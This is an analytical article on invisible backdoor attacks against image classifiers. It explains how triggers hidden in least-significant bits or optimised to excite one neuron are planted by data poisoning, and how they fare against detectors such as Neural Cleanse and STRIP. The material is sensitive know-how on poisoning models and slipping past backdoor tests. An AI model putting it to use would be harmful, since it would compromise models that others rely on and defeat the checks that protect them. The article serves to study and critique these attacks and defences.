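# Invisible image backdoors with triggers hidden in least-significant bits

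## How a backdoor trigger is hidden in an image's lowest bits

A backdoor is a behaviour trained into a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a chosen mark, called the trigger. In an image classifier, which assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the backdoor usually makes the model put any picture with the trigger into a class the attacker chose, while it still classifies ordinary pictures correctly. Attackers commonly plant a backdoor by data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model trained on it misbehaves. Training adjusts the model's weights to fit the examples, so if some examples pair the trigger with a false label, the weights encode that pairing too.

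*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) is an early and much-copied demonstration of an image backdoor. Gu and colleagues picked a random share of the training images in MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. They copied these images, added one bright pixel or a small bright pattern to the bottom right corner of each copy, and changed the copies' labels. They then added the copies to the training set and retrained the network. In one version of the attack, the trigger made the network read one chosen digit as another, and they tried all 90 pairs with the one-pixel trigger. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the networks failed to give the attacker's label for at most 0.09% of digits with the trigger. A customer who checks such a network on held-out clean images will find nothing wrong, because none of them carries the trigger.

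The same method worked on road signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower, and the backdoored networks classified more than 90% of stop signs with these stickers as speed-limit signs. Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

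Anyone who looks at these images can see the trigger. Gu and colleagues remarked in a footnote that an attacker could choose a less noticeable one, but did not pursue the idea. *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2019) proposed two triggers meant to be learned by a network but missed by a person inspecting the images. The least-significant-bit (LSB) trigger is a fixed string of bits written over the lowest bits of an image. The regularised trigger is a faint perturbation optimised to excite a chosen neuron, with a penalty that keeps the perturbation small.

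The 2019 preprint of Li, Xue and colleagues (2021) included only regularised triggers. The 2020 revision added the LSB trigger, which is the "steganography" of the title, and experiments on MNIST. The final version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing* in September 2021.

### What the attacker has to control

The attack starts from an already trained classifier. The attacker writes the trigger into some images, replaces their true labels with the target label, and retrains the classifier on a mixture of these poisoned images and clean ones. The attacker wants the retrained classifier *h* to satisfy both *h(x) = y* and *h(F(x, p)) = t*, where *x* is an image with true label *y*, *F(x, p)* is the same image with trigger *p* applied, and *t* is the target label.

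Li and colleagues set this out as one optimisation inside another. The inner problem is ordinary retraining, which looks for the weights that best fit the clean and poisoned training images together. In the outer problem, the attacker tries to minimise the sum of two losses on validation images, one for clean images with their true labels and one for triggered images with the target label. Minimising the first loss protects clean accuracy, the share of untriggered images that the model classifies correctly. Minimising the second raises the attack success rate, the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to the target class. In the LSB experiments the backdoor is source-specific, so it should work only on images of one original class, such as 4s that the attacker wants the model to classify as 7s.

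In the paper's example, a company buys a face-recognition system for its doors from a malicious cloud provider. The company never sees the training images, so the trigger's invisibility helps the attacker only once the system is in use, when an administrator might look over the incoming pictures at the door. If a victim instead trains its own model on images someone else supplied, the trigger has to escape notice both in the training set and in use. Li and colleagues are not quite consistent about the access they assume the attacker has. Their threat model gives the LSB attacker the original training set, but a later comparison of the two methods suggests that a small set of images from the internet would be enough.

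The backdoor stays dormant until the model receives an input with the trigger, so the attacker must write the same bits into every image they want the model to misclassify. Anyone can put a sticker on an object in the street, but to add hidden bits, the attacker must alter the digital file after the camera records it and before the classifier reads it. Any processing in between that disturbs the low bits may wipe out the trigger. Li and colleagues acknowledge something similar when they argue that one kind of detector will fail against their attack because adding perturbations to a poisoned image can break the trigger.

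Anyone who compares a picture with its label can still notice the false label, because a stop sign labeled "speed limit" is wrong whatever its lowest bits contain. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, a later paper on backdoors, point out that several attacks leave the labels correct to get past this check. The LSB attack uses false labels, so its invisible trigger protects it only against a reviewer who scans images for odd marks. Otherwise it depends on the size of the dataset, and Li and colleagues do argue that closely examining so many images is too laborious for people.

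### Writing text into pixels

Steganography is hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking file. For images, the most widely used method is to overwrite least-significant bits. A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel, one each for red, green and blue. Each number runs from 0 to 255 and takes up eight binary digits, which are worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 from left to right. Changing the last digit, the least-significant bit, therefore changes the colour value by only 1.

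A colour value of 138 is 10001010 in binary (128 + 8 + 2). Hiding a 1 in it changes the last digit to 1, which gives 10001011, or 139. Hiding a 0 leaves the value unchanged, since it already ends in 0. Li and colleagues use the same example but misprint the binary for 138 as 10000110, which is 134. The error doesn't affect the method, because hiding a 1 raises the value by 1 either way.

Text goes in letter by letter. In the standard ASCII code a capital "A" is 01000001, so it occupies the last bits of eight colour values. With made-up values, the embedding looks like this:

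| | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value before | 138 | 139 | 137 | 140 | 141 | 143 | 142 | 140 |
| Bit of "A" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value after | 138 | 139 | 136 | 140 | 140 | 142 | 142 | 141 |

Four of the eight values change by 1, and the other four already had the right lowest bit. This is typical of most photographs, because an old bit matches the new one about half the time. The changes therefore vary from image to image, unlike a sticker, which adds the same pattern to every picture. The poisoned copies all end up with the same bits in the same places. The wording of the hidden text is irrelevant to the classifier, which never decodes it.

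Li and colleagues used the word "Apple" repeated 100 times, which takes 500 characters, or 4,000 bits. CIFAR-10, one of their three test sets for this attack, consists of colour photographs of 32 × 32 pixels, so each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, each with one least-significant bit. Those bits have room for only 384 characters, or 76 complete repetitions of the word. The text therefore fills every lowest bit in the image, and the remaining 928 bits of what is usually called an "LSB trigger" go into the second-lowest position, where a 1 adds 2 to the colour value.

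The change is still tiny, at most about 1% of the 0–255 scale for any colour value. In 2,144 of the 3,072 colour values, the text overwrites only the last bit, which changes the value by at most 1. In the other 928, it overwrites the last two bits, which can change the value by up to 3, for instance from 136 (10001000) to 139 (10001011). If the original bits are evenly mixed, about 2,000 of the 4,000 overwritten bits flip, and about 1,770 colour values, more than half, change.

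Li and colleagues allow changes to as many as the four lowest bits, which can shift a value by up to 15. They say that beyond this limit the difference from the original becomes dramatic. Four bits per value give a 32 × 32 colour image room for 12,288 bits, or 1,536 characters, and the usual trigger needs about a third of that. In one later test, on traffic signs, they lengthened the string to 120 "Apples". They also recommend longer text to make the backdoor easier to train, which gives an attacker a reason to move beyond the lowest bits to more visible ones.

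The digit images do not fit this account. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels with a single grey value each; Nguyen and Tran list it at that size, as do Gu and colleagues. Storing 4,000 bits would take just over five bits per pixel, so the text would fill the five lowest bits of every pixel and some of the sixth. Yet Li and colleagues report using the 500-character string on MNIST too, without explaining how it fitted. Perhaps they converted the digits to three-channel colour images, which would provide 2,352 values and keep the text within the two lowest bits. The high similarity scores they report for MNIST suggest this, because changes of 31 grey levels or more, scattered over a black background, would be hard to miss. But this is a guess, and the actual size of the change to the digits remains unknown.

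### How the paper measures invisibility

Li and colleagues compute two similarity scores between each original image and its poisoned copy to support the claim that people cannot see the trigger.

The first is the Perceptual Adversarial Similarity Score (PASS), from *Adversarial Diversity and Hard Positive Generation* (Rozsa, Rudd and Boult, 2016). A program aligns the altered image with the original, correcting for shifts, rotations and changes of viewpoint, then calculates their structural similarity. Around each pixel, it compares the two images' average brightness, contrast and pattern of light and dark, multiplies the three results together, and averages the products over the image. The brightness comparison is (2*ab* + *c*) / (*a*² + *b*² + *c*), where *a* and *b* are the local averages and *c* is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It equals 1 when the averages are equal.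 A PASS of 1 means that the images are identical.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018) introduced the second score, Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS). LPIPS runs both images through a neural network trained for another task, such as classification, and records the activations at several layers. It puts these on a common scale, takes their squared differences, weights them, averages over positions in the image and adds up the layers. The weights come from a large set of human judgements in which people chose which of two distorted versions of an image patch was closer to the original. An LPIPS of 0 means no difference.

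Li and colleagues compared their trigger with the two from BadNets, and these are the averages:

| Images | Score | BadNets single pixel | BadNets pattern | LSB trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PASS | 0.9890 | 0.9610 | 0.9994 |
| | LPIPS | 0.0068 | 0.0247 | 0.000027 |
| CIFAR-10 | PASS | 0.9916 | 0.9714 | 0.9997 |
| | LPIPS | 0.0079 | 0.0238 | 0.00014 |
| Traffic signs | PASS | 0.9909 | 0.9695 | 0.9997 |
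| | LPIPS | 0.0063 | 0.0214 | 0.00012 |

The LSB trigger scores best in every comparison. On CIFAR-10, its LPIPS distance is about 170 times smaller than that of the BadNets pattern. It even beats the single-pixel trigger, although it alters more than half the colour values in the image, because one large local change worsens both scores more than many tiny ones.

This ranking is convincing, but it is weaker evidence that people cannot see the trigger, and PASS is the weaker of the two scores. Rozsa and colleagues designed PASS to recognise a plausible view of the same scene, so it discounts small shifts and rotations that a viewer would notice. They also warned that the threshold for a perceptible change may vary with the network and the dataset. *Facial Attributes* (2018), a study of altered face images, used a cutoff of 0.95, and by that standard the plainly visible BadNets pattern would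 pass on all three sets of images. A score of 0.9714 is bad only relative to the competing score of 0.9997.

LPIPS appears to track human vision better than PASS does. Zhang and colleagues compared several measures with people's choices and found that networks trained for classification agreed with people 67% to 69% of the time, even before calibration. Structural similarity, the core of PASS, agreed 63.1% of the time, no better than a plain pixel-by-pixel distance at 63.2%. People agreed with one another 73.9% of the time. However, the people in the LPIPS study judged patches of 64 × 64 pixels, four times the area of a CIFAR-10 image. *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021) tested LPIPS on CIFAR-10 and found that it ranked models in much the same order as people did, but the scores themselves could differ widely. On one forced-choice test, a network scored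 38.83 by human answers and 4.00 by LPIPS. These studies do not establish an LPIPS value below which people stop noticing a change.

Li and colleagues report no test with human viewers, which would settle whether people can see the trigger. They infer from the scores that people will have more difficulty telling the poisoned image from the original. They also cite a watermarking paper on the limits of the eye, but the claim they take from it concerns only the lowest bit, and their trigger also uses the second-lowest. Nguyen and Tran did test viewers on their own trigger, a slight warping of the whole image, and on four older kinds. Viewers mistook 8.7% of the images with a visible patch for clean ones, and 38.6% of the warped images. The warp was by far the hardest of the five to spot, but viewers still identified most of the warped images, although Nguyen and Tran had called the warp imperceptible.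 The test did not include the LSB trigger, which changes values by at most 3 steps in 255 and would very probably have fooled more viewers.

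## Why a classifier learns a change that people cannot see

People probably can't see a pixel value change by at most 3 on a scale of 0 to 255, but the classifier receives the altered numbers directly, and training can use anything in them that helps predict the labels. Li and colleagues also had a precedent, since other researchers had trained neural networks to detect messages hidden in images' lowest bits.

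### How well the LSB backdoor works

In one MNIST test, Li and colleagues added an LSB trigger to 10% of the 4s and labelled them as 7s. After 20 epochs of retraining (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the network classified 98.17% of triggered 4s as 7s, while clean accuracy fell from 99.5% to 99.01%. They also reran the BadNets attack on the same pair of digits. Its visible pattern reached a 99.19% success rate in 5 epochs at the same poisoning rate. Its single bright pixel reached 99.49%, but required 80 epochs and poisoning half of the 4s. The LSB trigger was therefore harder to learn than the visible pattern but easier than the single pixel.

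The attack worked much less well on some pairs of digits. The lowest success rate among all 90 pairs was 68.22%, for 2s labelled as 6s, and the lowest clean accuracy was 96.19%, for another pair. Li and colleagues suggest that the network keeps some classes further apart than others and that a longer text would compensate, but they do not report testing this on the weak pairs.

The experiments on colour images used ResNet-18, a common 18-layer image classifier. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 4% of the source class gave a success rate of 96.6%. That class has 5,000 training images, so the attack poisoned about 200 of the 50,000 images in the full training set. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) required poisoning a much larger share of the source class, 22%, for a success rate of 95.11%. The paper does not explain the difference.

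The traffic signs also provided a control. Li and colleagues trained some networks on images with the same false labels but no hidden text:

| True class → target class | Success with trigger | Success with false labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Stop → speed limit | 92.59% | 0.00% |
| Warning → stop | 98.89% | 2.05% |
| Speed limit → warning | 96.41% | 0.00% |

False labels alone almost never led the networks to predict the target class, so the networks must have learned to respond to the altered bits.

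The classifier learns a longer text in far fewer epochs. On CIFAR-10, at a poisoning rate of 5%, retraining took 300 epochs to converge with a text of 200 characters and only 11 with 600. Longer texts also raised the success rate but made the images less similar to the originals. An attacker who does the training can use a short text and train for longer, but one who only supplies the images has more reason to use a long text, because they cannot decide how long the victim trains.

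### How thousands of small shifts add up

Li and colleagues left why the backdoor works inside the network to future work, but a simple calculation that is not in their paper suggests an answer. Suppose that the lowest bits of clean images are random, equally likely to be 0 or 1. Writing a 1 over such a bit raises the colour value by 1 half the time and otherwise leaves it unchanged, so the average shift is +0.5. Writing a 0 gives an average shift of −0.5. The letter "A", 01000001, therefore shifts eight successive values by −0.5, +0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5 and +0.5 on average. Because every poisoned image gets the same text in the same places, these average shifts form a fixed pattern.

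A filter can add up all the colour values in an image, with a weight of +1 where the trigger's average shift is upward and −1 where it is downward, so that every average shift raises the total. The usual 500-character text shifts most values in a CIFAR-10 image by an average of 0.5. In the 928 values where it also overwrites the second-lowest bit, the average shift is 1.5 if the two new bits match and 0.5 if they differ. Over all 3,072 values, the trigger raises the filter's total by about 2,200, an increase that varies by only about 40 from image to image.

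In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) described a similar effect in unpoisoned models. They argued that many tiny changes, each aligned with a linear model's weights, can add up to a large change in its output, and that this change can grow in proportion to the number of input values. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography". In a backdoor attack, the attacker creates this alignment deliberately, using poisoned examples that pull the weights towards the trigger during training.

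*A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) objects that a model's ordinary activations also grow with image size, so the effect of a small change need not grow relative to them. In its test on 3s and 7s from MNIST, images enlarged to 200 × 200 pixels were no more vulnerable than the small ones.

This objection applies to the filter above because the picture itself also contributes to the total. If each colour value varied independently between pictures, with a standard deviation of 60 levels, the total would have a standard deviation of about 3,300, which would hide a shift of 2,200. However, neighbouring values in a photograph tend to be similar, while the signs in the pattern change every few values, so much of the picture cancels out. If a filter could reduce the unpredictable part to 5 levels per value, the standard deviation of the total would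 be about 280, roughly an eighth of the trigger's shift. The 60 and the 5 are only illustrative, but they show that the trigger's size matters less than how much clean images already vary in the same pattern.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) supports this conclusion with a proof. For a linear classifier trained with squared error on idealised data, a trigger of a given strength works best along the pattern in which clean data vary least. Triggers also worked better along patterns with little natural variation when the researchers trained ResNet-18 on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the images poisoned. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) covers the extreme case, where clean data do not vary at all in some direction. A linear classifier can then learn a trigger in that direction without changing its answers on clean data.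 The LSB trigger on CIFAR-10 is not such a case, because the lowest bits of photographs vary. MNIST comes closer, because the trigger leaves nearly the same marks on the black background of every poisoned digit.

The calculation also fits the result on trigger length. The average shifts add up to 800 for a 200-character text and about 2,800 for a 600-character text, largely because overwriting a second-lowest bit shifts a value by 1 instead of 0.5. A stronger trigger does not always help the attacker, though. When Flynn and colleagues strengthened the trigger in the training images but not in the test images, the success rate rose and then fell. A very strong trigger makes the poisoned images so easy to classify that they hardly affect the weights. Li and colleagues lengthened the text in both the training and test images, so their results do not conflict with this.

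A real network can do more than add up shifts. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) compares a linear classifier with a model that has one extra trainable neuron, which squares its input. In the linear model, success depends on *r* × *s*², where *r* is the poisoning rate within the source class and *s* is the strength of the trigger. Using a hundredth as many poisoned images therefore requires a trigger ten times as strong. In the other model, training turns the extra neuron towards the trigger, and squaring makes its response grow much faster for inputs that contain the trigger than for the rest. Success then depends on *r* × *s*⁴, so the same reduction in poisoned images requires a trigger only about three times as strong.

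Seddik and Seddik also trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, either letting the internal features adapt or holding them nearly fixed. At every poisoning rate, a weaker trigger was enough to backdoor the networks whose features could adapt. This may help explain how 200 faintly altered images can be enough to plant a backdoor. However, their theory assumes a trigger that changes every image identically, and the LSB trigger does so only on average.

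The averaging argument requires the bits to stay in place. Moving a CIFAR-10 image sideways by one pixel moves the pattern by three colour values, and most of the shifts no longer line up. Many people who train image classifiers crop and mirror the training images at random, which would spread the pattern over many positions and make the average shifts partly cancel. Li and colleagues mention neither crops nor flips. If they used neither, their reported success rates may overstate how often the attack would work against a victim who uses them. However, ResNet-18 slides small filters across the image and combines their outputs, so it may instead respond to short stretches of the repeated text, which it could still detect after some movement. The experiments do not show whether the network relies on these stretches or on the fixed positions of the bits.

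### Triggers built around one neuron

With the LSB trigger, the attacker picks a text in advance and the network has to learn a response to it. Li and colleagues' second method starts from a response the network already has. It builds on the Trojaning attack, in which the attacker designs a visible patch to activate chosen neurons.

The last layer of ResNet-18 computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the activations, or outputs, of the neurons in the layer before it. The attacker picks the neuron with the largest weight in the target class's score. Starting from random noise *p*₀, the attacker then searches for the trigger *p* that minimises

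*θ* × |*A*(*p*) − *c* × *A*(*p*₀)| + *λ* × size(*p*)

where *A* is the chosen neuron's activation, and *θ* and *λ* set the importance of the two terms. Li and colleagues set *c* to 10, so the first term shrinks as the activation approaches ten times its starting level. The second term penalises large triggers. The two conflict, because a larger trigger excites the neuron more easily. The search therefore concentrates first on the activation, for up to 2,000 steps, and then on shrinking the trigger to a chosen size. Li and colleagues tried three measures of size:

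| Penalty | Formula | Effect on the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| L2 | √(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²) | Keeps the overall change small but can spread it over the whole image |
| L0 | The number of pixels where *p* is not 0 | Confines the change to a few pixels but lets it be strong there |
| L-infinity | The largest absolute value of any *p*ᵢ | Limits the change to each value but can alter all of them |

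Ordinary gradient descent handles L0 and L-infinity badly. For L0, Li and colleagues repeatedly froze the pixels with the least influence on the neuron until only the permitted number remained unfrozen. For L-infinity, they penalised only values above a cap, and lowered the cap by 10% each time all the values fell below it.

The attacker then poisons training images chosen at random from all classes to create a universal backdoor, which should work on images of any class. Because the search excites the neuron with the trigger alone, Li and colleagues checked that the trigger still excited it when added to 10,000 test images. An L2 trigger of norm 20 raised the neuron's average activation from 0.22 to 0.63. Since the neuron already responds to the trigger, the model learns the backdoor quickly, and about five epochs were enough with 5% of the whole training set poisoned.

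On CIFAR-10, the L2 triggers succeeded more than 90% of the time, even with a norm under 5. GTSRB was again harder, and success rose above 80% only when the norm exceeded 9. Yet in another GTSRB test, with a different network and 10% of the images poisoned, a trigger of norm 1 succeeded 91.92% of the time, so the required size evidently depends on more than the dataset. The L-infinity results are harder to interpret because Li and colleagues write that the search gets stuck below a norm of 0.6 but also report a success rate of 98.57% at 0.1.

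These norms are also hard to translate into visible changes because they depend on the scale of the pixel values. Li and colleagues keep the trigger's pixel values between 0 and 255. If they also measured the norms on that scale, an L2 norm of 5 would mean a typical change of less than a tenth of a level, which would be lost when the image is saved in whole numbers. If they measured them on values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it would mean a typical change of about 23 levels, far more than the LSB trigger makes.

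The LSB trigger also has better perceptual scores than the regularised triggers. On CIFAR-10, the L2 trigger of norm 10 has an LPIPS distance of 0.0156 from the original, about 110 times the LSB trigger's. The L-infinity trigger (0.0295) and the L0 trigger (0.0313) both score worse than the plainly visible BadNets pattern (0.0238). Li and colleagues compared the regularised triggers with the Trojaning patch, which scores 0.0414, and this comparison makes the triggers look better hidden than they are. *DEEPSWEEP* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reproduced success rates of about 98% for the L2 and L0 triggers while testing defences, and classed the L0 trigger as visible.

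### Later ways of hiding the signal

Some later attacks did not use a fixed pattern. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2021), a different group, Li, Li and colleagues, trained one network to hide a short string in an image and another to read it back. The hiding network adapts its changes to the picture, so each image is altered differently. With 10% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 99% of the time on 200 classes from ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and on a set of celebrity faces.

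They then gave each test image a perturbation made for another image. The attack's success rate on ImageNet fell from 99.5% to 23.3%, so the classifier there had learned more than a fixed pattern of shifts. On faces it fell only from 100% to 98.1%, which they suggest may be because faces resemble one another. These image-specific perturbations were larger than the usual LSB trigger. They changed colour values by up to about 83 steps on ImageNet, compared with 3 for the LSB trigger on CIFAR-10.

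*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) uses reduced colour depth as the trigger. It rounds each colour value from 8 bits to 5, which leaves 32 levels instead of 256, and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels to avoid visible bands. Success rates exceeded 99.7% on all four datasets when every triggered image had the same target class.

Rounding moves a given pixel up in some pictures and down in others, so its average shift is close to zero and adding up pixel values reveals little. The classifier must instead detect that the values between the rounded levels are missing. Wang and colleagues found this hard to teach by ordinary training and developed a special procedure, which requires the attacker to control the training. Even so, the attack succeeded less often when they kept 7 bits, which changes a pixel by at most about one level before the rounding errors spread to neighboring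 pixels. The LSB trigger is nearly as faint but needs only ordinary retraining. This is consistent with the average-shift calculation, though the two experiments differ in other ways too.

Wang and colleagues also tested their trigger on people. Forty participants, who had learned how the attacks work, misjudged 49.4% of the clean and altered traffic signs they saw, about the rate expected from guessing. Rounding to 5 bits can move a value by about 4 levels even before the errors spread, more than the usual LSB trigger does, so the result is good indirect evidence that people would miss the LSB trigger as well.

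The conflict between strength and invisibility reappeared in a different kind of model. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Backdoor Triggers in Image Editing Model via Deep Watermarking*, attacked a model that edits pictures according to written instructions. They used three existing watermarking programs to mark 10% of the training images, and trained the model to output one fixed picture whenever the watermark was present:

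| Watermark | LPIPS distance from original | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| VINE | 0.003 | 55.2% |
| RoSteALS | 0.031 | 89.4% |
| StegaStamp | 0.055 | 95.6% |

The least visible watermark was also the least effective. Chen and colleagues attribute the differences in effectiveness to how far each watermark moves the image in the model's compressed internal representation. They also found that the two stronger triggers, StegaStamp and RoSteALS, depended heavily on position. Both still worked more than 85% of the time after JPEG compression. Cropping and resizing the marked images cut success to 19.7% for StegaStamp and 3.2% for RoSteALS, and rotation cut it to below 2% for both.

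## Whether tests of the trained model find the backdoor

A customer who receives only a trained classifier cannot search its training images for poison, but can test the model. Li and colleagues argue in their abstract that their attacks "effectively thwart" two such tests, Neural Cleanse and TABOR. Their experiments support this for Neural Cleanse only when the backdoor has a single source class or when every class has its own backdoor. In both cases, the attack probably evades the test for reasons other than invisibility.

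### How Neural Cleanse works

Wang, Yao and colleagues observed in *Neural Cleanse* (2019) that a small change, the trigger, makes a backdoored model classify images of any class as the target class, whereas making it classify them all as an ordinary class takes a much larger change. The defender needs the model and some correctly labelled clean images, and tests each class in turn as a possible target.

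For each class, a program searches for the smallest trigger that sends the images of all other classes there. This trigger consists of a colour pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Each colour value *x* becomes

(1 − *m*) × *x* + *m* × Δ

so a mask value of 0 leaves the pixel alone and a value of 1 replaces it. The search minimises the classification error for the candidate class plus *λ* times the sum of the mask values. It adjusts *λ* so that more than 99% of the images still reach that class.

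The defender now has one mask size per class and looks for an abnormally small one. Suppose five classes have masks of size 20, 80, 90, 100 and 110. The median is 90, the distances from it are 70, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and the median distance is 10. Multiplying this by 1.4826 gives 14.8, which is comparable to a standard deviation. The anomaly index of a class is its distance from the median divided by this number, so the class with the smallest mask has an index of 70 / 14.8 = 4.7. Neural Cleanse flags classes with small masks and an index above 2.

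Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six models with visible triggers. All six had an index above 3, while the matching clean models were below 2. On GTSRB traffic signs, the trigger was a white square of 16 pixels, and the recovered mask had a size of 14.71.

Later results were more mixed. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) found that a threshold of 2 sometimes produces very many false alarms. *Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that the search can get stuck and miss even visible patches, or find a near-perfect trigger for a class that nobody poisoned. One such "trigger" on CIFAR-10 looked like an actual aeroplane. Researchers still use the method, for example in *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), but one run is noisy evidence, and Li and colleagues give a single result for each attack.

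### Three tests on traffic signs

Li and colleagues rewrote Neural Cleanse for a different software library and ran it on GTSRB. They tried universal backdoors, source-specific backdoors, and models with a separate trigger for each of the 43 classes. These are the classes that Neural Cleanse flagged, with the highest anomaly index in brackets where they report it (a dash means no result):

| Trigger | Universal, true target 28 | Source class 4 only, true target 7 | All 43 classes are targets |
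|---|---|---|---|
| Visible square | 2, 12, 28 | – | – |
| LSB | – | 0, 1, 2 | none (1.37) |
| Regularised, L2 | 28 | 0, 1, 2 | none (1.80) |
| Regularised, L0 | 0, 28 | 0, 1 | none (1.22) |
| Regularised, L-infinity | 11, 28 | 0, 1, 2 | none (1.57) |

Neural Cleanse flagged the true target of every universal backdoor, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that it detects these attacks. The regularised triggers produced fewer false alarms than the visible square.

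Li and colleagues also argue that Neural Cleanse can't reconstruct a trigger that covers the whole image, because it looks for a small, local one. However, a faint trigger doesn't necessarily need a large mask. A mask value of 0.01 in all 1,024 pixels of a 32 × 32 image adds up to only about 10, less than the 16 of the white square. With a black-and-white pattern, that mask shifts a mid-range colour value by about 1.3 levels, more than the LSB trigger's typical average shift. The search may therefore find a small mask for a universal LSB backdoor too, but Li and colleagues don't report testing this.

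In the source-specific test, Neural Cleanse missed the true target for all four triggers. But it flagged other classes each time, so a customer who rejects any model with a flagged class would have rejected all four models. Li and colleagues do not report the result for a clean model, which would show whether classes 0, 1 and 2 are flagged even without a backdoor. The LSB attack in this test used heavy poisoning, with 1,980 poisoned images and a poisoning rate of 100% within the source class.

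### Why Neural Cleanse missed these backdoors

Neural Cleanse looks for a single change that makes the model classify images from every other class as the target class. If the trigger works only on images from class 4, that change must still move the other 41 classes into class 7 without using the backdoor. There is therefore no reason to expect an unusually small mask for class 7, whether or not the trigger is visible.

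Li and colleagues attribute the misses to this point, which they credit to a paper by Xiang, Miller and Kesidis. Li and colleagues' source-specific test included no visible trigger, so it cannot show that invisibility contributed. A companion paper by the same three researchers, *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2019), comes closer to providing the missing control because it changes the number of source classes while keeping the trigger equally faint.

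The trigger was a chessboard pattern that brightened every other pixel of a CIFAR-10 image by about 1.3 levels. On a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, its L2 norm was 0.2. By the same measure, the usual LSB trigger changes a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.24, so the two are similar in strength. Xiang and colleagues trained 25 models with poisoned images from all nine non-target classes, 25 with poisoned images of cars only, and 25 clean ones:

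| Detector | Found, nine source classes | Found, one source class | False alarms on clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse, default | 100% | 16% | 16% |
| Neural Cleanse, L2 version | 100% | 64% | 28% |
| Search of each class pair | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The default version of Neural Cleanse found every universal backdoor that used this barely altered image, but very few of the source-specific ones. Detection therefore depended on the number of source classes.

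The last row shows Xiang and colleagues' own detector. For every ordered pair of classes, it searches for a small perturbation that moves at least 80% of the first class's images into the second. It then fits a probability distribution to the perturbation sizes that a clean model would plausibly give, and raises an alarm if the smallest perturbation is too small to fit that distribution. The 92% is the share of the 25 cases in which the detector named a correct pair of classes. It named the correct target class in all 25.

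Wang, Yao and colleagues had already proposed a version of Neural Cleanse that checks each ordered pair of classes, and it worked in a test on MNIST. This takes much more computation than checking each class once, since GTSRB, for example, has 43 classes but 1,806 ordered pairs. They suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could avoid most of the extra computation, but left that to future research.

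A faint trigger makes a backdoor easier to find with this kind of search, because the smallest change that activates the backdoor can be no larger than the trigger itself. Conversely, Wang, Yao and colleagues found that on GTSRB, white squares larger than 14 × 14 pixels escaped detection because their masks were as big as those of clean classes. The pair-by-pair detector would probably find LSB backdoors too, but none of these studies tested it on them, and an LSB trigger, unlike the chessboard, changes each image slightly differently.

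In the third test, the attack evades Neural Cleanse in another way. If every class has a backdoor, all the masks are small and none stands out. This also works with visible triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues found that their outlier test became unreliable on GTSRB once more than 8 of the 43 classes were targets, although their search still recovered the triggers. With all 43 classes infected, retraining the model on images with the recovered triggers and correct labels cut the average attack success rate to 2.83%.

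Some faint triggers escape detection, and these experiments do not show why. In *Imperceptible and Multi-channel Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022), one backdoored CIFAR-10 model had a highest Neural Cleanse anomaly index of 0.81, below the 1.32 of a clean model. Passing Neural Cleanse is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean.

### Claims without experiments

The abstract's claim also covers TABOR, which extends Neural Cleanse with penalties that favour a small, compact trigger in a corner of the image. An LSB trigger doesn't fit that description, so TABOR might well miss it. However, Neural Cleanse still flagged the target class of the regularised triggers, even though they too violated its assumption that the trigger is small. Li and colleagues report no experiment with TABOR, so their claim about it remains a conjecture.

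They also claim that their attacks resist unlearning, the kind of retraining described above, because the triggers that Neural Cleanse recovers look nothing like the real ones. But a recovered trigger can work for unlearning without resembling the real one. For one face-recognition model, Wang, Yao and colleagues recovered a trigger less than a tenth the size of the original and in a different place. Retraining with it cut the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 3.7%, although retraining with clean images alone cut it to 10.9%.

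STRIP tests each image that arrives at the classifier by blending it with several clean images and classifying the blends. Blends of an ordinary image get varied classes because the other images interfere, but a strong trigger keeps forcing the same class. Li and colleagues argue that blending would break their faint triggers, so poisoned images would get varied classes too.

STRIP could plausibly fail to detect the LSB trigger. Blending two images evenly halves the trigger's average shift, and the second image adds its own variation. A source-specific backdoor is further protected because a 4 blended with other digits may no longer look enough like a 4 to activate it. These are only reasons to expect STRIP to fail, since Li and colleagues did not run it.

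Li and colleagues did not run ABS either. This tool changes the activation of one neuron at a time and looks for any neuron that strongly raises the score of one class whatever the input. They describe it but don't explain why it would miss their attacks. It seems well suited to detecting their regularised triggers, which each rely on a single neuron.

### Traces in the model's activations

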